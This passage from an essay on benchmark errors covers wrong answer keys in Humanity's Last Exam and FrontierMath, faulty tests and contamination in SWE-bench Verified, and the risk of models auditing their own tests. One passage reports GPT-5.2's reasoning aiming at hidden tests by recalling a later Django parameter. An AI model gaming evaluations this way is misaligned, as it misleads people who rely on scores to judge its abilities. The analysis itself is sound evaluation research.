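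That is a good reason not to conclude much from the program. But the exam analogy works less well for Tower of Hanoi, where the thousandth move takes no more understanding than the tenth. Writing the list of moves requires the same rule as writing the program, plus a very low error rate. The list is a fair test of whether a model can carry out a long procedure unaided, and the models of early 2025 failed it.

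Others have since treated this as an engineering problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes how MAKER, a system built from language models, completed more than a million steps without a mistake. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, or over ten million tokens at Lawsen's rate, so the work has to be spread over many separate responses. The result shows that error-prone models can be part of a reliable system, but it doesn't show that any one of them could write the list alone.

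The evidence on single models is getting old. In April 2026, Utsho and colleagues reported that accuracy dropped sharply, often by more than 50%, across nine kinds of puzzle for models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Those models predate GPT-6 Astra, whose efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the thresholds have since moved considerably. However, ARC-AGI-3 responds to every move, which makes it a more forgiving test than writing out a thousand moves without feedback.

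Flaws in the test caused the failures in River Crossing with six or more pairs and in Tower of Hanoi with 13 or more disks. The models were responsible for the failures in Tower of Hanoi with seven to ten disks and in River Crossing with two or three pairs. Their weakness in Tower of Hanoi looks mostly like unreliable execution, while in River Crossing they failed to keep track of a simple rule over a handful of moves. It is harder to tell whether the test or the models caused the failures in Blocks World. Lawsen quotes Apple's prompt as asking for the "minimum sequence of moves", which can be far harder to find than just any valid sequence, although the simulator accepted any valid solution. The revised paper prints the prompt without the word "minimum".

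## Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. Its 2,500 questions came from nearly 1,000 contributors, and many cover topics as specialised as pharmacy rules or the diet of an insect. A short program could have detected Apple's unsolvable puzzles, but a person has to check these answers against the literature. Critics soon found that many of the answer keys were wrong, and much of the problem came from how the organisers chose the questions.

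### Keeping the questions that models failed

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark's questions were selected. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and a rationale, a short explanation of why the answer is right. Several leading models then attempted the question. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question went forward only if they did no better than chance. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through.

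Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored these questions, but they did not have to fully verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers and a second group of experts chose the final questions. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the 50 best questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

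Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that strong models failed, and a model can fail a question because it is hard or because its answer key is wrong. Selecting questions this way raises the share with wrong keys. Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions and 5% of them, or 100, have wrong keys. If the models answer 80% of the 1,900 sound questions correctly, 380 of those remain. If the models' answers match a wrong key only 5% of the time, 95 of the 100 flawed questions also remain. The exam then has 475 questions, and 20% of them have wrong keys.

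The 5% and the 80% are invented, but the effect can be roughly estimated from the real pass rate. If 13,000 of 70,000 submissions passed the filter, including nearly all of those with wrong keys, then wrong keys were about five times as common after the filter as before. The true factor may differ, because some of the 70,000 attempts were probably new versions of the same question.

Human review can undo part of this. If the reviewers in the example caught half of the bad questions and rejected no sound ones, the share of wrong keys would fall to 11%, still twice the rate among the submissions. A five-minute check is also more likely to catch obvious mistakes than errors that only a search of the specialist literature would reveal.

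In April 2025 the organisers removed errors that the public had correctly reported through a bug bounty. They also removed questions whose answers were easy to find online, and identified candidates by looking for questions that a model answered correctly only with web search. Removing searchable questions made the exam's answers harder to look up, but it probably also made wrong keys slightly more common among the remaining questions, because a key that agrees with the web is more likely than most to be right.

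The filter also affected what people wrote, because a contributor who wants a prize has to find a question that models get wrong, and an obscure or ambiguous one will do. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, blames this incentive for what it calls "gotcha" questions. One asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key says oganesson, and scientists have made only five atoms of it. FutureHouse objects that oganesson would probably be a solid, that it may be too reactive to count as noble, and that published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

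### A question about ampules

Another question asks for the beyond-use date of a single-dose ampule punctured in a sterile environment. A beyond-use date is the deadline for using a medicine once it is opened or prepared. The answer key gives one hour. In the rationale, the question's author cites chapter 797 of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for sterile preparations. The author concedes that the best practice is to use an ampule immediately, but says the chapter allows an hour from puncture or opening.

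FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, not ampules. An independent expert agreed. On their reading, the right answer is to use the ampule immediately. The distinction makes sense because a needle can pierce a vial's stopper, while an ampule is sealed glass that has to be snapped open. The word "puncture" in the question fits a vial better, so the question writer may have confused the two.

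FutureHouse also found a likely source of the confusion, a slide in meeting materials on the California pharmacy board's website. The slide can give the impression that the hour covers ampules, and AI research tools often repeat it. Under the answer key, a model gets credit for relying on the slide but not for applying the chapter as FutureHouse reads it. A reviewer with five minutes would have seen a plausible rationale citing an official standard and had little reason to open the standard itself.

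FutureHouse's case against another key is weaker. The question is what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the key is nectar. FutureHouse found no record of this. One study of stomach contents in snakeflies and related insects found aphids and occasionally pollen, but no nectar. However, the question's writer says in the rationale that several papers do record nectar. FutureHouse's failure to find them shows that the key is hard to verify, which is a fault in an exam question, but it does not show that the key is wrong. An auditor's count of wrong keys depends partly on how many cases like this it includes.

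### Why the audits give different figures

FutureHouse published its audit in July 2025. It used a literature-search agent called Crow and some outside experts to check the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Published research supported about half of the answer keys and directly contradicted 29%, with a stated margin of 3.7 points. The remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation, so the overall figure is less certain than the margin suggests.

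The organisers then ran their own check and added the results to their paper. Phan and colleagues report expert disagreement on 15.4% of questions across the exam and on about 18% in a subset covering biology, chemistry and health. The subset's figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions to produce HLE-Verified. Outside experts judged each question, answer key and rationale separately, and several models attempted each question eight times. Alibaba's own experts then weighed the evidence and passed 668 items unchanged. For items that looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose between them or combined them, which produced 1,143 revised items. The other 689 remain uncertain.

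This does not mean that 73% of the exam is faulty, because an item passed unchanged only if there was positive evidence that it was sound. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. When an engineering or humanities item did not pass, the team usually marked its question and key as uncertain, not wrong. Many revisions were minor. Notation and formatting accounted for 95% of the faults in the wording of computer science questions, and some revisions changed only the rationale, which does not affect a model's score.

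The score changes give a rough idea of how many revisions mattered. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on the full set of text-only questions and 38.04 points on those with a revised question or key. If its results on the other questions stayed the same, the revised ones make up 9.95/38.04, or 26%, of the set. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the last two.

| Audit | Questions covered | What counts as a problem | Share |
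|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | The literature contradicts the key | 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | Experts disagree | 15.4% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree | 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert dissents | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Whole exam | Any revision, even to the rationale alone | 46% |
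| Zhai and colleagues | Text only | Revised question or key | about 26% |

In biology and chemistry, much of the gap between the organisers' figure and FutureHouse's comes from the rule for flagging a question. The organisers' figure rises from 18% to 25% when one dissenter is enough, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. That rule also flags sound questions that a reviewer disputes by mistake. If each of three reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly disputing a sound question, there is a 27% chance that at least one will, but only a 3% chance that two or more will. But a rule that requires several dissenters can miss an error that only one narrow specialist would recognise. The ampule question could easily be such a case.

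The auditors also looked for different things. An agent that searches thousands of papers can find contrary evidence that an expert relying on memory would miss, but it can misread a paper or give too much weight to a poor one. Both sides had a stake in the result, since the organisers were defending their exam and FutureHouse was demonstrating its agent.

HLE-Verified offers some support for the higher figure. Zhai and colleagues judged 38% of the keys invalid among the biology and medicine items that did not pass unchanged. If those items make up the same share of biology and medicine as of the whole exam, about 28% of all the keys in the field are wrong. This estimate is rough because the real share could be quite different. For the exam as a whole, a reasonable range is probably 15.4% to 26%. Even the lower figure is three times the error rate assumed for submissions in the example.

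### The effect on scores

Zhai and colleagues report that their corrections raised scores by an average of 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 points on items with a faulty question or key. The table gives their results for text-only questions, as percentages. The last column is an estimate that assumes 26% of the questions had a revised question or key.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, corrected | Other questions |
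|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 | 46 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 | 36 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 | 31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 | 24 |

The corrections raised every score and narrowed some of the gaps between models, but hardly changed their ranking. GPT-5.2 was 7.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the original exam and 4.9 points behind on the corrected one.

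Every model also did better on the corrected questions than on the others, and Grok 4.1 did nearly twice as well, as one would expect if the filter let in wrong keys. A sound question had to be difficult to get into the exam, but a question with a wrong key could be easy, because even a correct answer would have counted as a failure. Once the key is corrected, models get credit for those answers. The gap may also have arisen because the other questions include the uncertain ones, some of which must have wrong keys, or because the experts leaned towards the models' answers when they wrote the new keys.

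Wrong keys also make models look more overconfident than they are. Models state their confidence in each answer, and evaluators measure how far this departs from their actual success rate. A model that is 95% sure of a right answer looks badly calibrated if the key is wrong. On the revised questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections.

A model's low confidence can help auditors find questions with faulty wording. When Zhai and colleagues repaired such questions, the models' average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points. Low confidence is less useful for finding a wrong key to a clear question, because the error in the key does not lower the model's confidence.

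### Letting models help decide what is an error

Models took part in most stages of HLE-Verified, attempting the questions, proposing repairs and checking the repaired items. One prompt describes a model as the "final adjudicator" among three candidate repairs, although human experts made the last decision. Zhai and colleagues treat failure by several strong models as a reason for experts to re-examine a question, and they do not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer is correct.

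These rules reduce the risk but do not remove it. The exam is most useful where an expert knows something that models get wrong, but on such a question the models may well give the same wrong answer, because they were trained on much of the same text. An expert who sees that answer next to the question author's may be drawn towards the models' answer. If that happens often, the corrected exam will mark the models' shared mistakes as correct, and scores will rise just as they would if the corrections were right. The experts could avoid this by deciding on their own answer before they see any model's.

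One of the published corrections shows how hard it can be to tell an error from a trap. The question is about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and a target model accepts or rejects them. As a sanity check, an engineer uses the same model for both roles. The question asks what acceptance rate to expect. The original key was a rate below 1, because a graphics processor uses different routines for the two roles and gets slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed the key to exactly 1. A token's chance of acceptance is

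min(1, P_target / P_draft),

and the two probabilities are equal if the models are identical. They argue that the author had confused a theoretical property with noise from the hardware. But an engineer who ran this check on real hardware could well see a rate slightly below 1, and that seems to be what the author wanted to test. A model that knew only the textbook formula would fail the original question and pass the revised one. The revision may therefore have replaced a question about practice with an easier one about theory, although the project's rules required repairs to preserve the purpose of each question.

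A mathematical correction is much safer. One question asks for the dimension of a certain space in algebraic geometry as a formula in n. A standard relation called the Euler sequence gives

(n + 1)² − (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 = n(n + 1)/2,

and the original key disagreed with this even for small n. Anyone who knows the relation can check the new key without relying on a model's opinion.

The team had a possible conflict of interest because some of its members work on Alibaba's Qwen models. There is no sign that this affected the results. Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, and four of the other six models gained more.

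Models can also make an audit too lenient. For the ampule question, an AI reviewer that found the misleading slide would confirm the wrong answer key and let the question pass.

### HLE-Diamond and the noise ceiling

Wrong keys limit how high a model can score. If 26% of the questions are faulty and a model matches the key on none of them, it can score at most 74%. The models in the table matched between 8% and 20% of the faulty keys, which would raise the limit to between 76% and 79%. If the organisers' figure of 15.4% is closer to the truth, the limit is at least 85%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The best models may therefore be close to what Scale Labs calls the noise ceiling, the point where they can improve their scores only by matching wrong keys.

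The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, an updated version with 1,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, they built it by cleaning and refining the original questions with input from research communities. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and 272 include an image. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse had earlier published a smaller, vetted subset of the chemistry and biology questions along with its audit.

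*Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5* (October 2026) reports a score of 68% on HLE-Diamond for Claude Opus 5.5. Artificial Analysis runs the test without tools, gives each model one attempt per question and uses GPT-5.6 Luna to grade the answers. For the original exam, its *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5. These scores come from different models, and the older test uses the 2,158 text-only questions while HLE-Diamond includes images, so the difference does not show that the keys are better. Models that cannot read images still have to answer all 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions, more than a quarter of them without the accompanying picture.

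The makers also maintain HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they have corrected over the past year using internal checks and advice from outside experts. In the September 2026 release, they replaced some easy questions with harder ones from a private reserve. This keeps the test difficult but could bring back the original problem of wrong answer keys. If the makers judge difficulty by how often current models fail, a reserve question with a wrong key will look very hard, and it will stand out even more with today's stronger models than it would have with those of 2024. The replacements therefore need a more thorough check than the five minutes that the first reviewers had to spend.

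## The FrontierMath audit that found errors in 42% of problems

In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath. The benchmark had seemed much less likely than Humanity's Last Exam to have wrong answer keys, because mathematicians wrote the problems and other mathematicians reviewed every one for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch AI also arranged second reviews of a random subsample to estimate how many errors remained. In November 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction, and compared this to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs.

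### How expert review missed so many errors

The estimated error rate stayed low for most of that time. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an original estimate of 7% and knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, or about six. It counted a problem as erroneous if the statement was fatally ambiguous, or if the answer key or the script that checks submissions had a fault.

The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, because an unlucky sample cannot explain the gap. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the reviewers caught every error they met, they would have had about a 1 in 3,500 chance of finding no more than one faulty problem, even in a sample of only 20. If the subsample was typical of the later benchmark, they caught about one in eight errors.

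This is less surprising given how much work a full check takes. A specialist needs hours or days to solve a typical problem, and a reviewer who reads the author's solution can approve the ideas without redoing every calculation. Suppose the circle puzzle asks for the number of regions with 100 points. An author who derives the right formula, but whose program stops one point early, will record 3,769,228 instead of 3,926,176. The argument is sound, and the wrong number looks as plausible as the right one. A journal referee would ask for a minor revision, but final-answer grading would mark every correct attempt wrong.

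Small risks also accumulate, so a careful author can still produce many faulty answer keys. In a made-up example, if an answer depends on 54 signs, indices and lines of code, and the author gets each one right 99% of the time, there is a 42% chance that at least one is wrong.

### From a disagreement to a correction

When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, the model may be wrong, or the fault may be in the key, the problem statement or the grading script. Each fault needs a different repair. In January 2026, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One was in the grading script, so Epoch AI could re-grade the models' existing answers. This showed that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem.

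The other fault was in the problem statement. The models had answered a different question from the one the author intended, so their old answers could not be used. Epoch AI corrected the statement and gave the problem again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. In the same update, Epoch AI corrected the statement of a public sample problem. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was correct for the question as printed but did not match the answer key.

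These were isolated repairs. According to henry, OpenAI then noticed during its own testing that FrontierMath had more errors than expected, and Epoch AI began an independent audit. Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians reviewed the problems one by one. On 11 May, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but waited for the human review before changing any scores. It released version 2 on 12 June. The table is based on Epoch AI's changelog.

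| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% | 338 |

The final count of 147 includes around 30 problems beyond the third of the 350 (about 117) that had been flagged by May. The mathematicians may have found these themselves, or the models may have flagged more after the notice appeared. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors in the whole 42% as "small but critical", so the errors in these additional problems were apparently more than matters of style.

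Epoch AI discarded more than a third of the faulty problems in Tier 4 but only 4% of those in Tiers 1 to 3. A likely reason is that repairing a research-level problem can itself take research, whereas a wrong sign in an easier problem takes little time to fix.

The most specific account of the errors comes from the blogger abvx, whose post *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* mentions lost or reversed signs, off-by-one answers, and correct ideas translated incorrectly into checking code. The post is cautiously worded and gives no counts, so it does not show which kind of error was most common, but it fits Epoch AI's description of the errors as small.

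### Higher scores, similar rankings

According to Epoch AI, scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. Both are expected if nearly every model failed the faulty problems. Models probably scored very low on those problems because FrontierMath's answers are hard to match by accident.

If a model scored zero on the faulty problems, its old score on Tiers 1 to 3 would have been about 57% of its pass rate on the sound ones. Multiplying every pass rate by 0.57 lowers the scores and narrows the gaps between them, but doesn't change the ranking.

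In January, Tier 4 had 48 private problems, each worth about two points. Fixing two of them that month raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score by up to four points, although the model had not changed.

The June audit had a much larger effect, which could easily be mistaken for progress. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI had reported that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old Tiers 1 to 3. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version. If GPT-5.4 Pro matched none of the faulty answer keys, it must have solved about 87% of the sound problems to score 50% overall. If it matched a tenth of the faulty keys, it solved about 80%. Most or all of the 37-point difference could therefore be due to the corrections.

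The same calculation suggests a real difference on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 old private problems, or 38%. Removing the seven discarded problems would raise this to 44%, assuming it had solved none of them. On the sound problems alone, its pass rate was probably around 60%, still well below the 88% that Fable 5 scored on the new version. The comparison is rough because the corrected problems may be easier or harder than those that were sound from the start.

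Scores on version 2 can be compared with one another. On Tier 4, abvx gives about 72.5% for GPT-5.5 and 75.6% for Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician. henry reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 90.2% for Claude Fable 5 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last figure to 98%, which, with 41 private problems, means the model missed one. Fable 5 scored 88% in June and 90.2% later, also a difference of one problem. On Tiers 1 to 3, Fable 5's 87% was the top score when version 2 came out.

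### Can models help to correct their own test?

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 helped to correct a benchmark on which their developers want high scores. This could bias the scores even if the models don't favour themselves. If auditors look mainly at problems that models fail, scores will rise each time they replace a wrong answer in the key with the model's answer. Wrong answers in the key that match the models' answers will stay there, and the models will keep getting credit for them.

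FrontierMath's large answers limit this bias. If a model and a problem's author make unrelated mistakes, they will almost never arrive at the same seven-digit number. They can still agree on a wrong answer if they share a plausible but false assumption. In the olympiad tiling problem, the true minimum is 2,112, but extrapolating from small grids gives 4,048. An author who extrapolated would put 4,048 in the key, and a model that did the same would pass.

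Using models from two companies gives some protection against one model's peculiar mistakes, but models with similar strengths may also share some blind spots. Epoch AI pooled more than a hundred old runs in six groups. Of the 165 problems solved, 140 were solved in at least two groups, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one problem that no other group had solved.

Agreement between models also doesn't show whether to fix the answer key or the problem statement. In the public sample problem, the models answered the printed question correctly, and an auditor could have changed the key to match. Epoch AI changed the statement instead. It did the same with the misstated Tier 4 problem, and most of the models it retested failed the corrected version. Adopting the models' answers would have been quicker and given them more credit, but it would have replaced the question the author intended with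 one worded by mistake.

The most important safeguard was human review. If a model flags a sign error, a mathematician can redo the calculation without trusting the model. This is easier than settling what a pharmacy standard means, as the reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam sometimes had to do. In both cases, the expert should ideally settle the disputed point before reading the model's explanation.

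The results show no obvious sign that the corrections favoured the models used as auditors, which henry names as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. If the corrections had built those models' mistakes into the answer keys, both should have risen relative to other models, but the rankings stayed similar. Fable 5, which led when the new version was released, was not a named auditor, although Anthropic makes both it and Opus 4.7.

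Later results provide a stronger check. By September, models had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once. Because the answers are so hard to guess, this is good evidence that the answer keys are correct for the 31 problems the audit left unchanged. It is weaker evidence for the 12 corrected problems, since a model's answer may have influenced the new key. In early December, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) still listed no further corrections. The lack of corrections is not very reassuring on its own, because Epoch AI had also known of few errors in October 2025.

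Such an audit also has to keep the test secret. OpenAI could see all the private problems in the old Tiers 1 to 3, but Epoch AI withheld the solutions to 53 of them and withheld 20 Tier 4 problems entirely. These held-out problems help show whether OpenAI's access gives its models an advantage. Sending the solutions to a developer's servers for an audit could undermine this check if the developer kept them and trained on them.

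Models have found similar faults in tests outside mathematics. aievaluation's *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes BenchGuard, in which frontier models audited benchmarks for AI agents. Many of the agents' apparent failures were due to faults in the tests, such as instructions that pointed to the wrong file or graders that rejected valid answers.

### Earlier judgments made with the old keys

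The published totals do not identify the faulty problems, so the audit's implications for earlier judgments have to be inferred. In general, the audit weakens claims about what models could not do far more than claims about what they could. A wrong answer key can cause any number of correct attempts to be marked wrong, but it rarely causes a wrong attempt to be marked correct when the answer is a long number.

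In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many FrontierMath problems were within models' reach. Models had by then solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once, and Epoch AI guessed that with further runs this share would level off below 70%. After allowing 10% for errors, it concluded that about 20% of the problems were probably out of reach. But if the private problems had the same error rate as the whole set, only about 166 were sound. Models may already have solved most of these, though probably not all, since some of the 165 were presumably faulty problems on which a model matched the answer key anyway.

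The audit also affects how to interpret GPT-5's earlier results. GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems with one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, but each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. However, extra runs won't produce an answer that matches an arbitrary wrong answer key, so even a perfect solver would have levelled off near 57%.

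As a check, Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 failed every time. If models had matched the answer keys for a quarter of the faulty problems, about 93 of the 125 unsolved problems would have been faulty, and the ten retested would have included about seven faulty ones on average. The test would then have shown little about GPT-5's ability.

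Technical faults also lowered some of the old scores. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 in July 2025, but Epoch AI ran into connection errors on 8 of the 48 problems and generally had to count those attempts as wrong. If the faulty keys and connection errors were independent, only about 25 of the 48 problems were unaffected by either. One correct answer out of 25 is still a poor result, so Grok 4 was probably weak on this material.

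The 2025 readings of o3-mini's traces should also remain mostly valid. When the model matched an answer key that was hard to guess, the key was probably right, so the audit gives little reason to doubt what the mathematicians found in the thirteen correct attempts. The case in which the model used a conjecture without proving it is as informative as it was before the audit.

The verdicts on the sixteen attempts marked wrong are less certain. If the 29 problems were typical of the old benchmark, about twelve were faulty, and most of those would be among the sixteen. o3-mini may still have failed the faulty problems through its own mistakes. The readers usually saw it try a few ideas and get no further, and correcting the answer key would not make those attempts right. The roughly three attempts that seemed very close to correct are the most worth rereading, since a correct solution can look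 like a near miss when the key has a wrong sign. The partition problem is probably not such a case, because the model never added up the final series. A reader who had written the problem might have found a faulty key especially hard to notice, having made the original mistake.

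## Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

A faulty test in a programming benchmark makes scores less reliable, just as a wrong answer key does in FrontierMath, but the errors arise differently. FrontierMath's errors are mistakes in questions that were written to be a fair test. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, two widely used programming benchmarks, use tests that software developers wrote to check changes to their own projects, not to evaluate models. OpenAI audited both benchmarks in 2026 and withdrew its support for each in turn.

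### How a past fix becomes a task

Many open-source projects use GitHub, where users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. A developer responds with a pull request, a proposed set of code changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turned resolved issues from 12 Python projects into tasks. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of code changes). It isn't given the tests or the developers' fix, which evaluators call the gold patch.

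*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass after the gold patch is applied. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after, and catch patches that break something else. The model gets credit only if its patch passes every test in both groups.

This procedure doesn't ensure that the issue and the tests match. A user writes an issue to start a discussion, while a developer writes the tests for one particular solution, often after making decisions that nobody added to the issue. OpenAI knew this, and in 2024 it had 1,699 of the tasks reviewed by three people each. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives the total number of reviewers as 93. The 500 tasks kept after the review became SWE-bench Verified.

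### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

Between the summer of 2025 and February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

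In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow, meaning they accepted only one way of writing the fix. In the task pylint-4551, the model must change pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes, to take account of Python's type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds). The developers put part of their fix in a new function named `get_annotation`, and a test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model writes an equally good function and calls it something else, the test file fails to load and none of its tests can run.

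In another 26 tasks, the tests were too wide, checking for work that the description didn't request. For example, sympy-18199 concerns a function that solves equations involving remainders. When used to find every x whose fifth power has the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17, the function missed x = 0, which is a solution because 289 is 17 × 17. The description covers only this fault, but the original pull request also fixed two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues. The last seven faulty tasks had other kinds of problems.

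The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. Across the whole benchmark, the audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16.4%. This is a minimum, since nobody reviewed the other 362. o3 passed those consistently, so few of their tests probably reject every reasonable solution, but many could be too lenient. A model that solved every task except the 82 would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time.

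Earlier estimates were lower. Brand and Denain inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives about 6% of the benchmark, and extending it to tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved gives 10%. These estimates were lower even though Brand and Denain deliberately counted borderline cases as invalid. OpenAI may have found more invalid tasks because it assigned more reviewers to each one, and a single reader can easily miss a small mismatch between an issue and a test. Epoch AI, which published Brand and Denain's review, still gives the estimate of 5 to 10% on its page but now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

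A result from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, seems to conflict more sharply with OpenAI's. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), maintainers of three of the projects looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a wrongly rejected patch in only one task, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%. Unlike OpenAI, METR asked whether a particular patch deserved to pass, and a patch with a mistake of its own can also face an unfair test. The maintainers were also strict, accepting only 68% of the projects' original human-written fixes when METR didn't say who had written them.

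Running a task's tests on an alternative fix gives firmer evidence that they are too strict than reading them does. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way. Before counting a task's tests as too strict, the auditors (Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol) had to write a different fix and show that the tests rejected it. They found such a fix for 1,091 of 2,265 tasks, or 48%, though the two models still disagreed about 128 of these. Someone must still judge whether the alternative fix is valid, but anyone can inspect it. This high rate suggests that reusing developers' tests causes the problem, and that human review had removed many bad tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

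### Successes on nearly impossible tasks

If the tests check for something that the task description doesn't mention, even an excellent programmer should usually fail. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points of its benchmark score, slightly more than the record rose over the previous six months.

One of them was django-14725, a task from the web framework Django. Its tests require a new parameter named `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly call for. In its chain of thought, GPT-5.2 wrote that this parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Django introduced `edit_only` in version 4.1. The code given to the model was older than that release, so the model was apparently recalling a later document, such as the release notes.

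This is good evidence of contamination, but it does not show that OpenAI trained the model on the benchmark itself. The model could have learned the parameter from Django's public release notes, and an experienced Django programmer might know it too. The source makes little difference to how the score should be interpreted. A pass on this task shows that the model knew what Django's developers went on to do, but it is little evidence that the model could have fixed an unfamiliar project from the same description.

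The other 30 successes are harder to interpret individually. OpenAI accepts that some models might guess a name like `get_annotation`, especially if it follows the project's conventions, and its engineers may have been wrong to call some of the tasks nearly impossible. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all 30, because a model with a one-in-twenty chance of guessing the missing detail in each of the 82 faulty tasks would pass about four.

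OpenAI also tested for memorisation directly. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, gold patch and tests, then questioned another model for up to 15 turns to see what it could recall. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the gold patch, including a condition on the password that the fragment didn't mention. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from another project's code word for word. Given only a task's number, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a change to the pattern that Django uses to check usernames.

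A questioner that knows the answer can give it away, so OpenAI had a second model check the strongest cases for leaked hints. OpenAI published examples but no count, so it is unclear how much of the benchmark each model had memorised. Even if a model can recite a patch when questioned, it may not rely on memory when it works on the task.

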